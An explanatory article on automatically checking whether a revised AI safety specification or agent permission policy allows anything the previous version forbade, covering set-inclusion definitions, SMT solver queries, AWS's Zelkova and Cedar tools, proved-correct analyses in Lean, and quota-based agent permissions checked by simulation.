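# Automated refinement checking between successive versions of an AI safety specification

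## What does it mean for a new version of a safety specification to allow nothing new?

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of an AI system are acceptable. When developers revise one, it is hard to tell by reading the two versions side by side whether the new one allows anything the old one forbade. Refinement checking uses a program to compare them. When it succeeds, the program returns either a proof that the new version allows nothing new or a counterexample, which is a concrete action or behaviour that the new version allows and the old one forbade. The technique comes from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving facts about programs and designs. There it usually connects a design to a more detailed one. For example, *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) studies how to prove that a lower-level specification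 correctly implements a higher-level one. The same relation can be used to compare a specification with its predecessor.

### World model, specification and verifier

Safety specifications of this kind are central to a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can find failures but cannot give strong assurance that none remain. They propose giving AI systems quantitative guarantees that rest on three components.

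The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and it must predict what would happen after a given output. To check a rule against harming people, for instance, a verifier needs a model that connects actions to harm. Without one, it can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options from having no model, through black-box simulators and causal models audited by human experts, up to models proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. Human conduct is especially hard to model, so they suggest that the model include a range of things a person might do and that the guarantee hold for each of them.

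The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, using the world model's vocabulary. For a self-driving car, it might contain rules about lawful driving and physical harm. For automated medical research, it might limit how dangerous a proposed molecule may be. It can range from hand-written rules about narrow matters to a complete encoding of everything humans might want, though the latter remains hypothetical. "Harm" is vague and has disputed edge cases, and measurable proxies for it tend to stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for them. Most first drafts will probably need correcting because of such problems, so revision is likely to be routine.

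The verifier produces the guarantee, which in the most direct case is an auditable formal proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If no such proof can be obtained, the verifier may instead give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases. None of these guarantees requires understanding the AI system's inner workings.

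Unlike the verifier, which compares a system with a specification, a refinement check compares two specifications and needs no AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help people write specifications by, among other things, generating examples where two candidates differ. Each such example is a counterexample to refinement in one direction or the other.

### Versions as sets of behaviours

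Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the final state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property when every sequence it can produce is in the set. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, stresses that a behaviour is any sequence of states, whether or not it satisfies a specification. A specification therefore divides all behaviours into those it allows and those it does not.

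Write O for the set of behaviours that the old version allows and N for the set that the new version allows. The new version refines the old one when

N ⊆ O,

that is, when every behaviour in N is also in O. A counterexample is a behaviour in N but not in O, and refinement holds exactly when there is none. Checking the inclusion in both directions gives four possible outcomes.

| | O ⊆ N holds | O ⊆ N fails |
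|---|---|---|
| **N ⊆ O holds** | equivalent | new version tighter |
| **N ⊆ O fails** | new version looser | incomparable |

A refinement check alone only distinguishes the upper row from the lower row. Revisions in the upper row are tightenings, since they allow no behaviour that the old version forbade, and revisions in the lower row are loosenings, since they allow at least one. Incomparable versions are easy to misjudge because the revision also forbids something the old version allowed, and a summary of the change can mention only the new prohibition and still be true.

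The definition works for specifications that can be checked against one behaviour at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow requirements that cannot be checked this way, such as probabilistic ones. For example, a single run cannot satisfy or break a limit of one mistaken deletion per thousand runs. Inclusion still makes sense for such requirements, but the sets must contain whole systems instead of individual behaviours, and a counterexample must also be a whole system.

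### An office agent in three versions

In an invented example, an AI agent works in an office, where it can back up files, delete them and transfer money. People can approve a particular deletion or transfer.

- Version 1: the agent may delete a file only after backing it up, and may transfer at most 100 dollars at a time.
- Version 2: as version 1, but each deletion also requires a person's approval.
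- Version 3: as version 2, but a transfer that a person has approved may go up to 200 dollars.

Approvals can also occur under version 1, but they don't affect what it allows. They must be possible there because the three sets are comparable only if their members come from the same collection of behaviours.

| Behaviour | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up a file, then delete it without approval | allows | forbids | forbids |
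| Back up a file, obtain approval, delete it | allows | allows | allows |
| Delete a file with approval but no backup | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Transfer 150 dollars with approval | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Transfer 150 dollars without approval | forbids | forbids | forbids |

Version 2 refines version 1 because it keeps every condition of version 1 and adds one, so any behaviour that meets version 2's conditions also meets version 1's. This argument covers every behaviour, which no list of examples could do. The two versions are not equivalent, because only version 1 allows the backed-up but unapproved deletion. The approved transfer of 150 dollars is enough to show that version 3 loosens version 2, because only version 3 allows it. Version 3 also allows everything that version 2 does, so it is strictly looser. Versions 1 and 3 are incomparable, because only version 1 allows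 the unapproved deletion and only version 3 allows the approved transfer.

Whether the last permission is new depends on what the states record, because under version 1 the agent could already move 150 dollars as one transfer of 100 and another of 50. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* uses an observation function to pick out the visible part of each behaviour. One specification implements another when every visible behaviour of the first can also occur as a visible behaviour of the second. If the only visible effect of transfers is the balance at the end of the day, version 3 refines version 1, but if each payment is visible, it does not. A refinement result therefore always depends on the choice of what to observe, and anyone who reads a reported pass should know that choice.

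### Why comparing the texts is not enough

A text diff, the line-by-line comparison that programmers use, shows which words changed but not how the meaning changed. The same edit can have opposite effects. Raising 100 to 200 in "may transfer at most 100 dollars" loosens the specification, while raising 100 to 200 in "must leave at least 100 dollars in the account" tightens it. Replacing "at most 100 dollars" with "less than 101 dollars" changes nothing if transfers are in whole dollars, but permits a transfer of 100.50 if they can include cents. The meaning can also change when the text does not, since a revised world model can alter what counts as a backup. Two texts may also share almost nothing and still allow exactly the same behaviours. Lamport notes that two equivalent formulas in TLA+, his mathematical language for specifying systems, can look like specifications of systems with different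 numbers of processes.

Small changes in detail can also allow behaviour that nobody intended. The essay *Specification Refinement* gives the example of a counter that two threads, parts of a program running side by side, each increase by one. In the abstract specification, each increase is a single step. In the more detailed one, a thread first reads the counter and later writes back the value it read plus one. The TLA+ checker found a run of five states in which both threads read 0 and both wrote 1, so the counter finished at 1, which the abstract specification rules out. With a lock that keeps the threads from interleaving, the detailed specification does refine the abstract one. The locked version also refines the faulty one, because the faulty one allows every behaviour that the locked version does.

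According to the same essay, industry makes little use of refinement. This is partly because a detailed specification is much longer than the abstract one, and the difficulty of verification grows, as a rule of thumb, exponentially with length. Checking successive versions of a safety specification should avoid some of this difficulty, because they usually have the same level of detail and share most of their clauses.

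### Safety and liveness

All three office versions consist of prohibitions, and anyone reading a log of the agent's actions can identify when it breaks one. In formal methods, the word "safety" refers only to requirements of this type. In Lamport's definition, a behaviour violates a safety property exactly when some finite beginning of it does, and the last step of the shortest such beginning is the step that breaks the property. So if both versions are safety properties and the new one allows something that the old one forbade, there is always a finite counterexample that ends with the action that violates the old version.

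A liveness property requires that something happen eventually. Suppose a version of the office specification included the clause "every request to delete a file eventually receives an answer". No finite log could show a violation, since the answer might still come. This fits Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness, under which every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. Dropping the clause would loosen the specification, but the counterexample would be an infinite behaviour in which the agent never answers one of the requests.

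Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every behaviour except those in S but outside P. Then S ∩ L = P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would lie in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S. If the old version is S ∩ L, the new version N refines it exactly when N ⊆ S and N ⊆ L, so the two conditions can be checked separately. One proves N ⊆ S by showing that every step preserves some condition, and N ⊆ L typically by showing that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

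Despite this split, a liveness clause can forbid individual actions. In an example from Lamport, a number x starts at 1, and each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. A further clause requires x to be odd infinitely often. Multiplying by an even number once makes x even permanently, so the new clause forbids multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, although the rule for single steps still lists them as permitted. Lamport advises against writing system specifications this way because the rule for single steps no longer shows which steps are allowed. If a later revision deleted such a clause, those steps would be permitted again even though the rule that lists them had not changed.

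Dalrymple and colleagues warn that they use "safety" in the broad sense usual in AI, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour. A safety specification may therefore contain liveness clauses, and often should. An agent that does nothing satisfies all three versions of the office specification, and a version 4 that allowed only inactivity would refine them all. *Specification Refinement* points out that the old specification's guarantees carry over to the new one, but that any particular behaviour the old one allowed may no longer be possible. A pass is evidence that a revision gives no new permissions, but the system may still have lost the ability to do its work.

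### Chains of versions

Refinement is transitive. If version C refines version B and B refines version A, then any behaviour that C allows is also allowed by B, and therefore by A, so C refines A. If every version passes the check against its predecessor, the latest version therefore refines the first, provided that all the checks use the same world model and the same choice of what to observe. If a verifier has also proved that all the AI system's behaviours lie within the latest version, the system satisfies the original specification without a further proof.

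After a step in the chain fails, only a direct comparison with version 1 can show whether a later version refines it. In the office specification, the step from version 2 to version 3 fails. Suppose a later version adds to version 3 the condition that the agent test each backup before deleting the file. This version refines version 3 and passes its own check, but it still allows the transfer of 150 dollars that version 1 forbade. If the later version instead returns the limit to 100 dollars for all transfers, it does refine version 1.

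These distinctions matter most to people outside the organisation that writes the specification. A regulator, customer or journalist may see only the published versions and a note that someone approved each one, not the discussions behind them. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. If so, the approvals that deserve an outsider's attention are those that permitted something new. Checking each version against the one before it finds these approvals. A pass means that the new version permits nothing new, and a failure produces a counterexample, a specific behaviour that the outsider can ask about. There may be an excellent reason to permit the approved transfer of 150 dollars, for example, and the counterexample lets the outsider ask for it.

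## How does a solver compare two versions that judge one action at a time?

Some specifications judge each action separately, so a behaviour is acceptable exactly when every action in it is. Comparing two such versions requires no reasoning about sequences. If the new version allows only actions the old one allowed, it also allows only behaviours the old one allowed. If it allows even one action the old one forbade, a behaviour consisting of that action alone is a counterexample. To check the inclusion N ⊆ O, an SMT solver therefore only has to determine whether there is an action that the new version allows and the old one forbade.

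### The query for "newly allowed"

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The theories are sets of rules about numbers, strings, sets and other kinds of data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of the claim that x + y > x − y. A solver quickly finds a counterexample, such as x = 5 and y = −1. If y must be positive, the solver proves that the claim always holds. It cannot try every number, so it applies the rules of algebra and logic.

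To compare two versions, write each as a formula that is true of exactly the actions it allows. Then ask the solver whether any action can satisfy

New ∧ ¬Old,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no action is newly allowed, and the revision is a tightening. If the formula has a solution, the solver returns values that describe a counterexample.

In the office specification, versions 2 and 3 differ only in their rule for transfers. Let a be the amount in dollars, and let p be true when a person has approved the transfer. Version 2 allows a transfer when a ≤ 100. Version 3 allows it when a ≤ 100 ∨ (p ∧ a ≤ 200), where ∨ means "or". The query is

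(a ≤ 100 ∨ (p ∧ a ≤ 200)) ∧ ¬(a ≤ 100).

The last part contradicts the first alternative, so only p ∧ 100 < a ≤ 200 remains. An approved transfer of 150 dollars is a solution, so version 3 is a loosening. The solver might instead return 101 or 200 dollars, since it can return any solution. One counterexample proves that the new version allows something the old one didn't, but gives little idea of how much more it allows.

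The reverse query, Old ∧ ¬New, checks whether the new version forbids anything the old one allowed. Here it requires an amount that is both at most 100 and more than 100, so it is unsatisfiable, and version 3 is strictly looser than version 2. Each query tests one of the two inclusions, so together they always determine which of the four outcomes holds.

Whoever sets up the comparison has to choose the type of each variable, and that choice can turn a pass into a failure. For the change from "at most 100 dollars" to "less than 101 dollars", the query a < 101 ∧ ¬(a ≤ 100) has a solution only if a can include cents.

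### Margrave and Zelkova

The method comes from work on access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with which file or service. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a program that compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests whose outcome has changed. The paper called this change-impact analysis. Margrave could also check a policy against written requirements, but organisations rarely have a complete list of those, and comparing two versions doesn't require one.

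Fisler and colleagues use the example of a university's grading policy, under which students may receive their final grades and faculty may assign and view all grades. A careless revision added teaching assistants and gave them the same rights as faculty. Margrave found eight changes that granted new access, four of them involving final grades, which the revision should not have affected. When Margrave compared the original with a corrected revision, the only changes involved teaching assistants and internal grades. A later revision allowed relatives of faculty to take courses, and some of the newly allowed requests came from people who were also faculty. The policy's author had overlooked professors married to other professors, who could now both assign and receive grades. In each case Margrave listed the changes, but a person still had to notice what was wrong with them, and Fisler and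 colleagues say only that a vigilant user would do so.

Margrave turned each attribute-value pair, such as "role = faculty", into a yes-or-no variable and stored each policy as a decision diagram, a compact flowchart that leads from the answers to a verdict. This was fast, but Margrave handled only a restricted part of its policy language, without complex conditions or different types of data. SMT solvers, which Margrave did not use, add support for numbers, among other things, so they can handle a rule like "at most 100 dollars".

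*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which applies such solvers to the policies of AWS customers. Its basic operation is to decide whether one policy is "less-or-equally-permissive" than another. In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false, because Y also lets students read the class roster and lets strangers read the answers. Y is therefore much more permissive, even though it is the only one of the two with an explicit prohibition.

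Zelkova also compares policies with fixed bounds: an upper bound that no customer policy should exceed, and a lower bound that describes access that must remain. Similar bounds could help with safety specifications. Checking each version against an upper bound would catch permissions that nobody should ever add, even if somebody approved every revision. A lower bound would catch a version that refines all its predecessors only because it permits no actions.

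The policies that Zelkova compares can contain wildcards that stand for any text. This makes the comparison PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova solves 99% of queries about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds, so people who write access rules evidently seldom produce the hard cases. Hard cases may well be rare in rules for AI systems too, if people write them in a similar style, but nobody can infer that from Amazon's figures alone.

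### A deployed check on each revision

AWS sells a refinement check called CheckNoNewAccess. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* reference page, a user submits an existing policy and an updated one, and the service returns PASS or FAIL. PASS means that the updated policy allows no new access, and FAIL means that it "might allow new access". This wording leaves room for false alarms but not for missed permissions. For a safety specification, false alarms are the better kind of error, provided they are rare enough that reviewers keep taking failures seriously.

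In AWS's worked example, the existing policy lets its holder read the objects in a storage folder and list the folder's contents. The updated policy also lets the holder read the lists that record who has access to each object. The check returns FAIL and a message that the new access is in the policy's first statement. The message shows the reviewer where to look, but it isn't a full counterexample because it doesn't include a specific request that the new policy allows and the old one forbids.

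AWS launched the check in November 2023. Its announcement, *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*, suggests building the check into developers' automated release process, so that policies that meet the organisation's standards go through automatically and people look more closely at the others. Huawei Cloud now has a check of the same name that likewise reports whether a new policy adds permissions.

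### Cedar

Amazon designed Cedar, a language for access rules, with comparison in mind. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that each rule either permits or forbids a set of requests. A request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context (further facts such as the time). Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so it denies any request that no rule covers. The order of the rules makes no difference.

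In Cedar, version 3 of the office specification could keep the old rule for transfers of up to 100 dollars and add this one:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.approved && context.amount <= 200 };
```

Some revisions need no solver because of how Cedar combines rules. Adding a permit rule can never forbid anything new, and adding a forbid rule can never allow anything new. Removing a rule has the opposite effect. A reviewer can therefore tell from the text alone that a revision that only adds forbid rules is a tightening. This shortcut doesn't work when a revision rewrites conditions, or adds rules of one kind while removing rules of the other.

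Cedar's designers kept the language small enough for comparison to be decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the correct answer. Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a rule has no side effects. A schema declares which kinds of users, resources and actions exist and what attributes they have. A validator checks rules against the schema, so every valid expression has a known type that the solver also supports. Each rule can access only a finite number of entities, Cedar's word for the users, groups and objects that rules refer to. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier authorization language had a translation into SMT formulas that was both exact and decidable. Comparison can be undecidable in more expressive languages.

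### A rewrite that only looked equivalent

In June 2025, Amazon released an open-source tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists the tool's four verdicts, "equivalent", "more permissive", "less permissive" and "incomparable", which match the four outcomes of the two queries. Its example is a photo-sharing application whose original rule lets people view and comment on any photo they own, and on any PNG or JPEG file that is not private. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three. The first lets owners view and comment on their photos, the second lets everyone view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids access to private files.

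The original allows a request if the requester owns the photo (W), or if the photo is a PNG or JPEG file (I) and is not private (¬R). In symbols, this is W ∨ (I ∧ ¬R). The rewrite instead allows (W ∨ I) ∧ ¬R. Its new forbid rule applies to everyone, so owners are locked out of their own private photos. Replacing that rule with an exception to the image-file rule alone fixes the problem, and the tool then reports that the rules are equivalent.

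| Request to view a photo | Original | Rewrite | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, private photo | allows | forbids | allows |
| Owner, public photo | allows | allows | allows |
| Someone else, public PNG | allows | allows | allows |
| Someone else, private PNG | forbids | forbids | forbids |

Checking only for new access would have passed the faulty rewrite, because a rule that locks owners out allows nothing new. Only the reverse query finds the mistake. Organisations that automatically approve every tightening would accept the faulty rewrite, so it makes sense to run both queries even when only loosenings need a person's approval.

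The tool also gives a separate verdict for each combination of principal type, action and resource type. For example, versions 1 and 3 of the office specification are incomparable as a whole, but version 3 is tighter on deletions and looser on transfers. A reviewer worried about new permissions can go straight to the transfers. The revision as a whole refines the old version only if it refines it for every combination.

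### Proving that the comparison is correct

All these tools translate rules into formulas, and a mistake in the translation can be easy to miss. Backes and colleagues discuss the pattern ab\*bc, in which the asterisk stands for any characters. An easy mistake is to translate it as "starts with ab and ends with bc", which also fits the name abc, although the pattern does not match it. Suppose an old version allows only names that match the pattern and a new version also allows abc. With the faulty translation, the old formula would also be true of abc, so the query would not detect that the new version is looser.

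*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for building analyses of Cedar rules together with proofs that the analyses are correct. Torlak wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. One analysis, verifyImplies, takes two sets of rules and decides whether the second allows everything the first allows. This is a refinement check when the new version is first and the old version is second. Swapping them gives the reverse query.

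Torlak uses the example of an online learning platform to show how the parts of SymCert work together. On this platform, anyone may take a level-100 course in the category CS. The example checks whether the rules deny every request, which is a simpler question than refinement, but an analysis of two versions goes through the same steps.

The symbolic compiler first translates each rule into a formula. The platform could have any courses and categories, so the compiler represents their attributes and their places in the hierarchy by unknown functions, which the solver can define in any way. The formula must also represent errors, such as a sum too large to store. Cedar does not apply a rule that produces an error, so an error in a forbid rule can let a request through. The symbolic authorizer then combines the formulas as Cedar combines rules, so that a request is allowed only if at least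 one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

The solver also has to respect the hierarchy. No category can contain itself, and a course in one category also belongs to every category above it. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. The rule can never apply, but without these constraints the solver would find a false solution in which the teams contain each other. Requiring "for every team" that it does not contain itself would rule this out, but formulas with "for every" make the problem undecidable, so the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". SymCert's hierarchy enforcer therefore adds the constraints only for the entities that can be looked up when the rules are evaluated, which Cutler and colleagues call the footprint. On the learning platform, these are the requested course and the category CS.

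The solver then finds a solution with a course called Lean 101, which has level 100 and belongs to the categories CS and All. This is not yet a usable counterexample because the solver's function for categories covers infinitely many of them, and a real platform has finitely many. The function also places every category under All, including All itself. The constraints allow this because All is outside the footprint.

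To repair the solution, SymCert's counterexample extractor first keeps the solver's hierarchy for entities in the footprint and gives every other entity no parents, which removes the circle. It then discards all entities except those that occur in the rules, the request or the repaired functions. Only finitely many remain, because the solver describes each function by a finite table and a default value. The result is a concrete case in which Alice asks to take Lean 101 and the rules allow it. The repair cannot affect the verdict, because it leaves everything the rules use unchanged.

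Torlak proves that each analysis is sound and complete. Soundness means that a pass is never wrong, so if verifyImplies reports that the old version allows everything the new one allows, no well-formed request is newly allowed. Completeness means that a failure is never wrong, so every reported counterexample is a well-formed request that the new version allows and the old one forbids. The constraints on the hierarchy must therefore be loose enough not to hide real counterexamples, which would break soundness, and strict enough to exclude impossible ones, which would break completeness. Both theorems assume that the solver itself works correctly. AWS runs Zelkova a billion times a day even though Torlak describes it as sound but not complete, which means its passes are reliable but its failures may be false alarms.

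The proofs took about 500 hours and the programs about 160. An earlier attempt in another language had produced some 8,000 lines of proof that were hard to maintain. Afterwards, Torlak built the five analyses and proved them correct in one working day. AWS's production service uses a Rust version, to which the proofs do not directly apply. Its developers compare its answers with those of the Lean version on random inputs every day.

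Torlak also measured the speed of a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The median time was under 20 milliseconds to generate a query and under 40 milliseconds to solve it. In three of the eight applications, the tool found potential authoring mistakes, such as a rule that has no effect because another rule already covers its requests. The rule sets were small, with 2 to 15 rules each, and the queries compared rules within one set, not an old version with a new one. One type of query checked whether one rule implies another, so the times are still a fair indication for refinement checks of similar size. The mistakes are a weaker guide to what a comparison of versions would find, because a redundant rule may be harmless.

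### Requests and their consequences

AI agents that call tools make requests much as the users of a cloud service do. This method therefore fits rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, such as the office agent's limit on transfers. Progent, a system for controlling the privileges of AI agents, uses the same query on its own policies. Amazon's experience suggests that developers could check every revision of the tool-call rules in a safety specification within seconds.

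Whether an action causes harm depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a rule forbids transfers that would leave the office unable to pay wages. A Cedar rule cannot predict whether a transfer will do that, so another program would have to estimate the balance after the transfer and include it in the request, where the rule could compare it with a minimum. If both versions read the same estimate, a pass holds for any estimate, because the solver's check covers every possible value. But a pass is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. If developers replace the program that makes it, the rule's practical effect may change considerably even though the formulas stay the same.

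Even facts about who exists and what they can do may come from outside the rules. Margrave at first reported violations by people who were both faculty and students. Fisler and colleagues ruled these out by adding the assumption that nobody is both. If E is such an assumption, the query becomes

E ∧ New ∧ ¬Old.

Each added assumption leaves the solver fewer possible counterexamples. This removes false alarms when the assumption is true, but a false assumption can also hide a real counterexample, so the check passes when it should fail. If the university later admits a lecturer as a student, earlier passes that assumed no lecturer is a student no longer cover that person. Anyone who publishes the result of such a check should also publish its assumptions.

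The query also takes earlier events as given. Version 1 lets the agent delete a file only after a backup, which the formula can represent with a variable b that is true when a backup exists. The solver can then prove that version 2's condition, b ∧ p, is tighter than b. The proof does not depend on whether the agent made the backup or how long ago it was made, as long as both versions use b in the same way. However, a formula about a single transfer can express a limit of 500 dollars a day only if something keeps a running total, and the agent's own actions change that total.

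## What changes when permission depends on earlier actions?

Suppose the office agent may transfer at most 500 dollars a day, and a revision lowers the limit to 400. Let t be the total it has already transferred that day and a the amount of the next transfer. The old version allows the transfer when t + a ≤ 500, and the new one when t + a ≤ 400. Any values that meet the new condition also meet the old one, so a solver can prove that the revision allows no transfer that the old version forbids, whatever the running total. Each transfer raises t by the same amount under both versions, so the result also holds for a whole day's sequence of transfers.

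Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2006) prove a general form of this argument in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*. They model a policy's surroundings as a machine that moves from state to state, and a policy can only block moves. If, in every state reachable under policy P, policy Q permits everything P permits and denies nothing more, then the machine can also reach all those states under Q. In their example, a conference reviewer may read a paper's scores only after submitting a review of it. Submitting the review changes the record in the same way under either policy.

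The argument fails when a revision changes how actions update the record, which can easily happen when actions use up permissions. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access Control* (Bauer, Bowers and colleagues, 2006) gives the examples of authority to open a door once and authority to spend money. Such permissions can also govern AI agents. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a system that keeps a budget for an agent's task and deducts from it as the task proceeds.

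### A wider permission that blocks a task

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how such a revision can go wrong. Agenra is a language for writing an AI agent's permissions, together with a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The permissions form an ordered list, and each has a quota, the number of times the agent may use it. The program counts each call against the first matching permission that has quota left, a rule called first-fit allocation.

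In the paper's example, a task may delete two objects, A and B, once each. In the old version, permission 1 allows one deletion of B and permission 2 allows one deletion of A. The revision extends permission 1 to cover either object and leaves permission 2 unchanged. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the quotas left on permissions 1 and 2, which start at (1, 1) in both versions.

| Sequence | Old version | New version |
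|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A uses permission 2 (1, 0); B uses permission 1 (0, 0) | A uses permission 1 (0, 1); no permission is left for B |
| A, then A | A uses permission 2 (1, 0); no permission is left for A | A uses permission 1 (0, 1); A uses permission 2 (0, 0) |
| B, then A | B uses permission 1 (0, 1); A uses permission 2 (0, 0) | B uses permission 1 (0, 1); A uses permission 2 (0, 0) |

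The new version blocks the legitimate sequence "A, then B" and allows the forbidden sequence "A, then A". The two versions are therefore incomparable, even though the revision only added an object to a permission. A developer who tests only "B, then A" will not detect either problem.

Comparing single actions doesn't reveal the problem either. At the start, both versions allow deleting A or B, so they look equivalent. A more careful comparison would have the solver try every value of the remaining quotas, r₁ and r₂, as it did with the running total. Both versions allow deleting B when r₁ > 0. The old version allows deleting A when r₂ > 0, and the new one when r₁ > 0 or r₂ > 0. The solver would therefore find the new version strictly looser, suggesting that every old task still works. It misses the lost sequence because it gives both versions the same remaining quotas, whereas after one deletion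 of A the old version has (1, 0) left and the new one has (0, 1).

In this small case, one could rewrite both versions in terms of what the agent has done. The old version lets the agent delete any object it has not deleted before. The new one lets it delete B only as its first deletion, and A as its first or second. The two queries then find both differences. But if the new version also had a permission 3 for one deletion of B, the number of past deletions would no longer determine what the agent may do next. Deleting A and then B would leave permission 2 unused, while deleting B and then A would leave permission 3 unused, so the next allowed action would depend on the order. In general, the comparison has to cover whole sequences of actions.

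### Choosing permissions more cleverly

Replacing first-fit allocation would solve only part of the problem. First-fit uses permission 1 on A when permission 2 would have done. A program that looked for the best assignment could allow "A, then B" if the agent requested both deletions in one call, but it would still allow "A, then A" unless each object also had its own limit.

No rule for choosing which permission to use solves the problem completely when calls arrive one by one. The example derives from Barth and Mitchell's work on digital music licences in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (2006). They proved that any algorithm that chooses which right to use as each action occurs will sometimes refuse an action under a more flexible licence that it allows under a stricter one. *Agenra* includes a short proof of the underlying difficulty. Suppose one permission covers a single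 use of A or B, and another covers a single use of A or C. The agent first uses A. If the program uses up the permission for A or B, the agent can no longer use B, and if it uses up the other, the agent can no longer use C. Either action would have been possible with the right choice, but the program must choose before the agent's next action is known.

Barth and Mitchell propose either restricting licences to a well-behaved class or letting the player revise its past choices. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues keep the fixed order in which the player uses rights, and check each revision for lost sequences. Their test case is a licence from Barth and Mitchell's paper. It allows one play from songs a, b and c, and one play of song d under a dated right that the player uses first when it can. Extending the dated right to cover a as well raises the number of allowed sequences of at most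 two plays from 11 to 15, but "a, then d" is no longer allowed because playing a now uses up the dated right.

### What to ask about whole sequences

Let O and N now be the sets of action sequences that the old and new versions allow. Refinement still means N ⊆ O, so "A, then A" is a counterexample to it. But "A, then B" matters too, and a refinement check ignores lost sequences. Let W be the set of sequences that legitimate work needs. The revision should then pass two checks:

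- N ⊆ O: the new version allows no sequence that the old one forbade.
- W ⊆ N: the new version allows every sequence that legitimate work needs.

The second check is needed because a version that forbids everything, such as the office version that allowed only inactivity, would pass the first. The University of Oxford's manual for FDR, a program that checks refinement between communicating processes, describes a stricter comparison that also records which events a process can refuse after each sequence. The new process may refuse only what the old one could refuse after the same sequence. This comparison would catch the widened permission, which refuses B after A. But it would also reject every real tightening, because the old version of a permission list definitively allows or forbids every call. Even requiring a person's approval for deletions would fail, because the agent would then refuse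 unapproved deletions.

The same difficulty arises if W contains everything the old version allowed, because only an equivalent version could then pass both checks. For a tightening, someone must decide which old sequences must remain allowed. In the office specification, W might include backing up a file, obtaining approval and then deleting the file, but not deleting it without approval. If W leaves out a task that people rely on, a new version can pass both checks and still block that task.

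Agenra's certificates are proofs of preservation that Lean can recheck. They establish O ⊆ N for the kinds of call that the application declares, whereas refinement requires N ⊆ O. A certified revision therefore keeps all the old sequences but may also allow any number of new ones. Agenra searches separately for forbidden sequences, up to a fixed length. This search checks the new version against a description of what is forbidden, not against the old version, so a loosening passes if its new sequences don't fit the description.

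### Matching one step at a time

Nobody can check O ⊆ N by listing all the sequences when there is no limit on their length. Agenra uses a simulation, a relation between the states of two systems under which one system can match each step of the other. As Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, explain, a simulation generally concerns single states and steps instead of entire runs. To prove O ⊆ N, the relation must meet two conditions:

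1. The starting states of the old and new versions are related.
2. Whenever an old state and a new state are related and the old version allows an action, the new version allows it too, and the resulting states are again related.

The two versions start in related states, so the new version allows the first action of any sequence that the old version allows, and the resulting states are again related. The same reasoning applies to each later action, so the new version allows the whole sequence, whatever its length. If the relation pairs each old state with exactly one new state, it is a refinement mapping, a form common in TLA+ proofs. If the two versions swapped roles, the same conditions would prove refinement, N ⊆ O.

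In the example of A and B, the revision could add a permission 3 for a further deletion of A instead of widening permission 1. We can then relate two states when permissions 1 and 2 have the same quotas left in both and permission 3 is unused. Because permission 3 comes last, the new version always charges the same permission as the old one. Every sequence the old version allows is therefore still allowed, and "A, then A" is now allowed too. If the revision widens permission 1, no simulation exists. A simulation must relate the starting states, so it must also relate the states after a deletion of A, where the old version allows B and the new one doesn't.

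Raising a quota also keeps every old sequence, but the proof is less obvious because the two versions may charge different permissions. The proof relates an old state to a new one when every permission has at least as much quota left in the new state. If the old version charges permission j for a call, j also has quota left in the new version, so the new version charges either j or an earlier permission k. If both charge j, both lose one unit and the relation still holds. If the new version charges k, then k had nothing left in the old version, or first-fit allocation would have charged it there too. The new version therefore still has at least as much of k left after losing one unit.

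Agenra recognises three kinds of edit that always preserve the old sequences: adding permissions at the end of the list, raising quotas, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks the two conditions. Lean rejects any relation that fails either one, so a mistaken proposal cannot produce a false certificate. The proofs also cover arguments that the permissions don't depend on, such as the text of an email, without trying every possible value.

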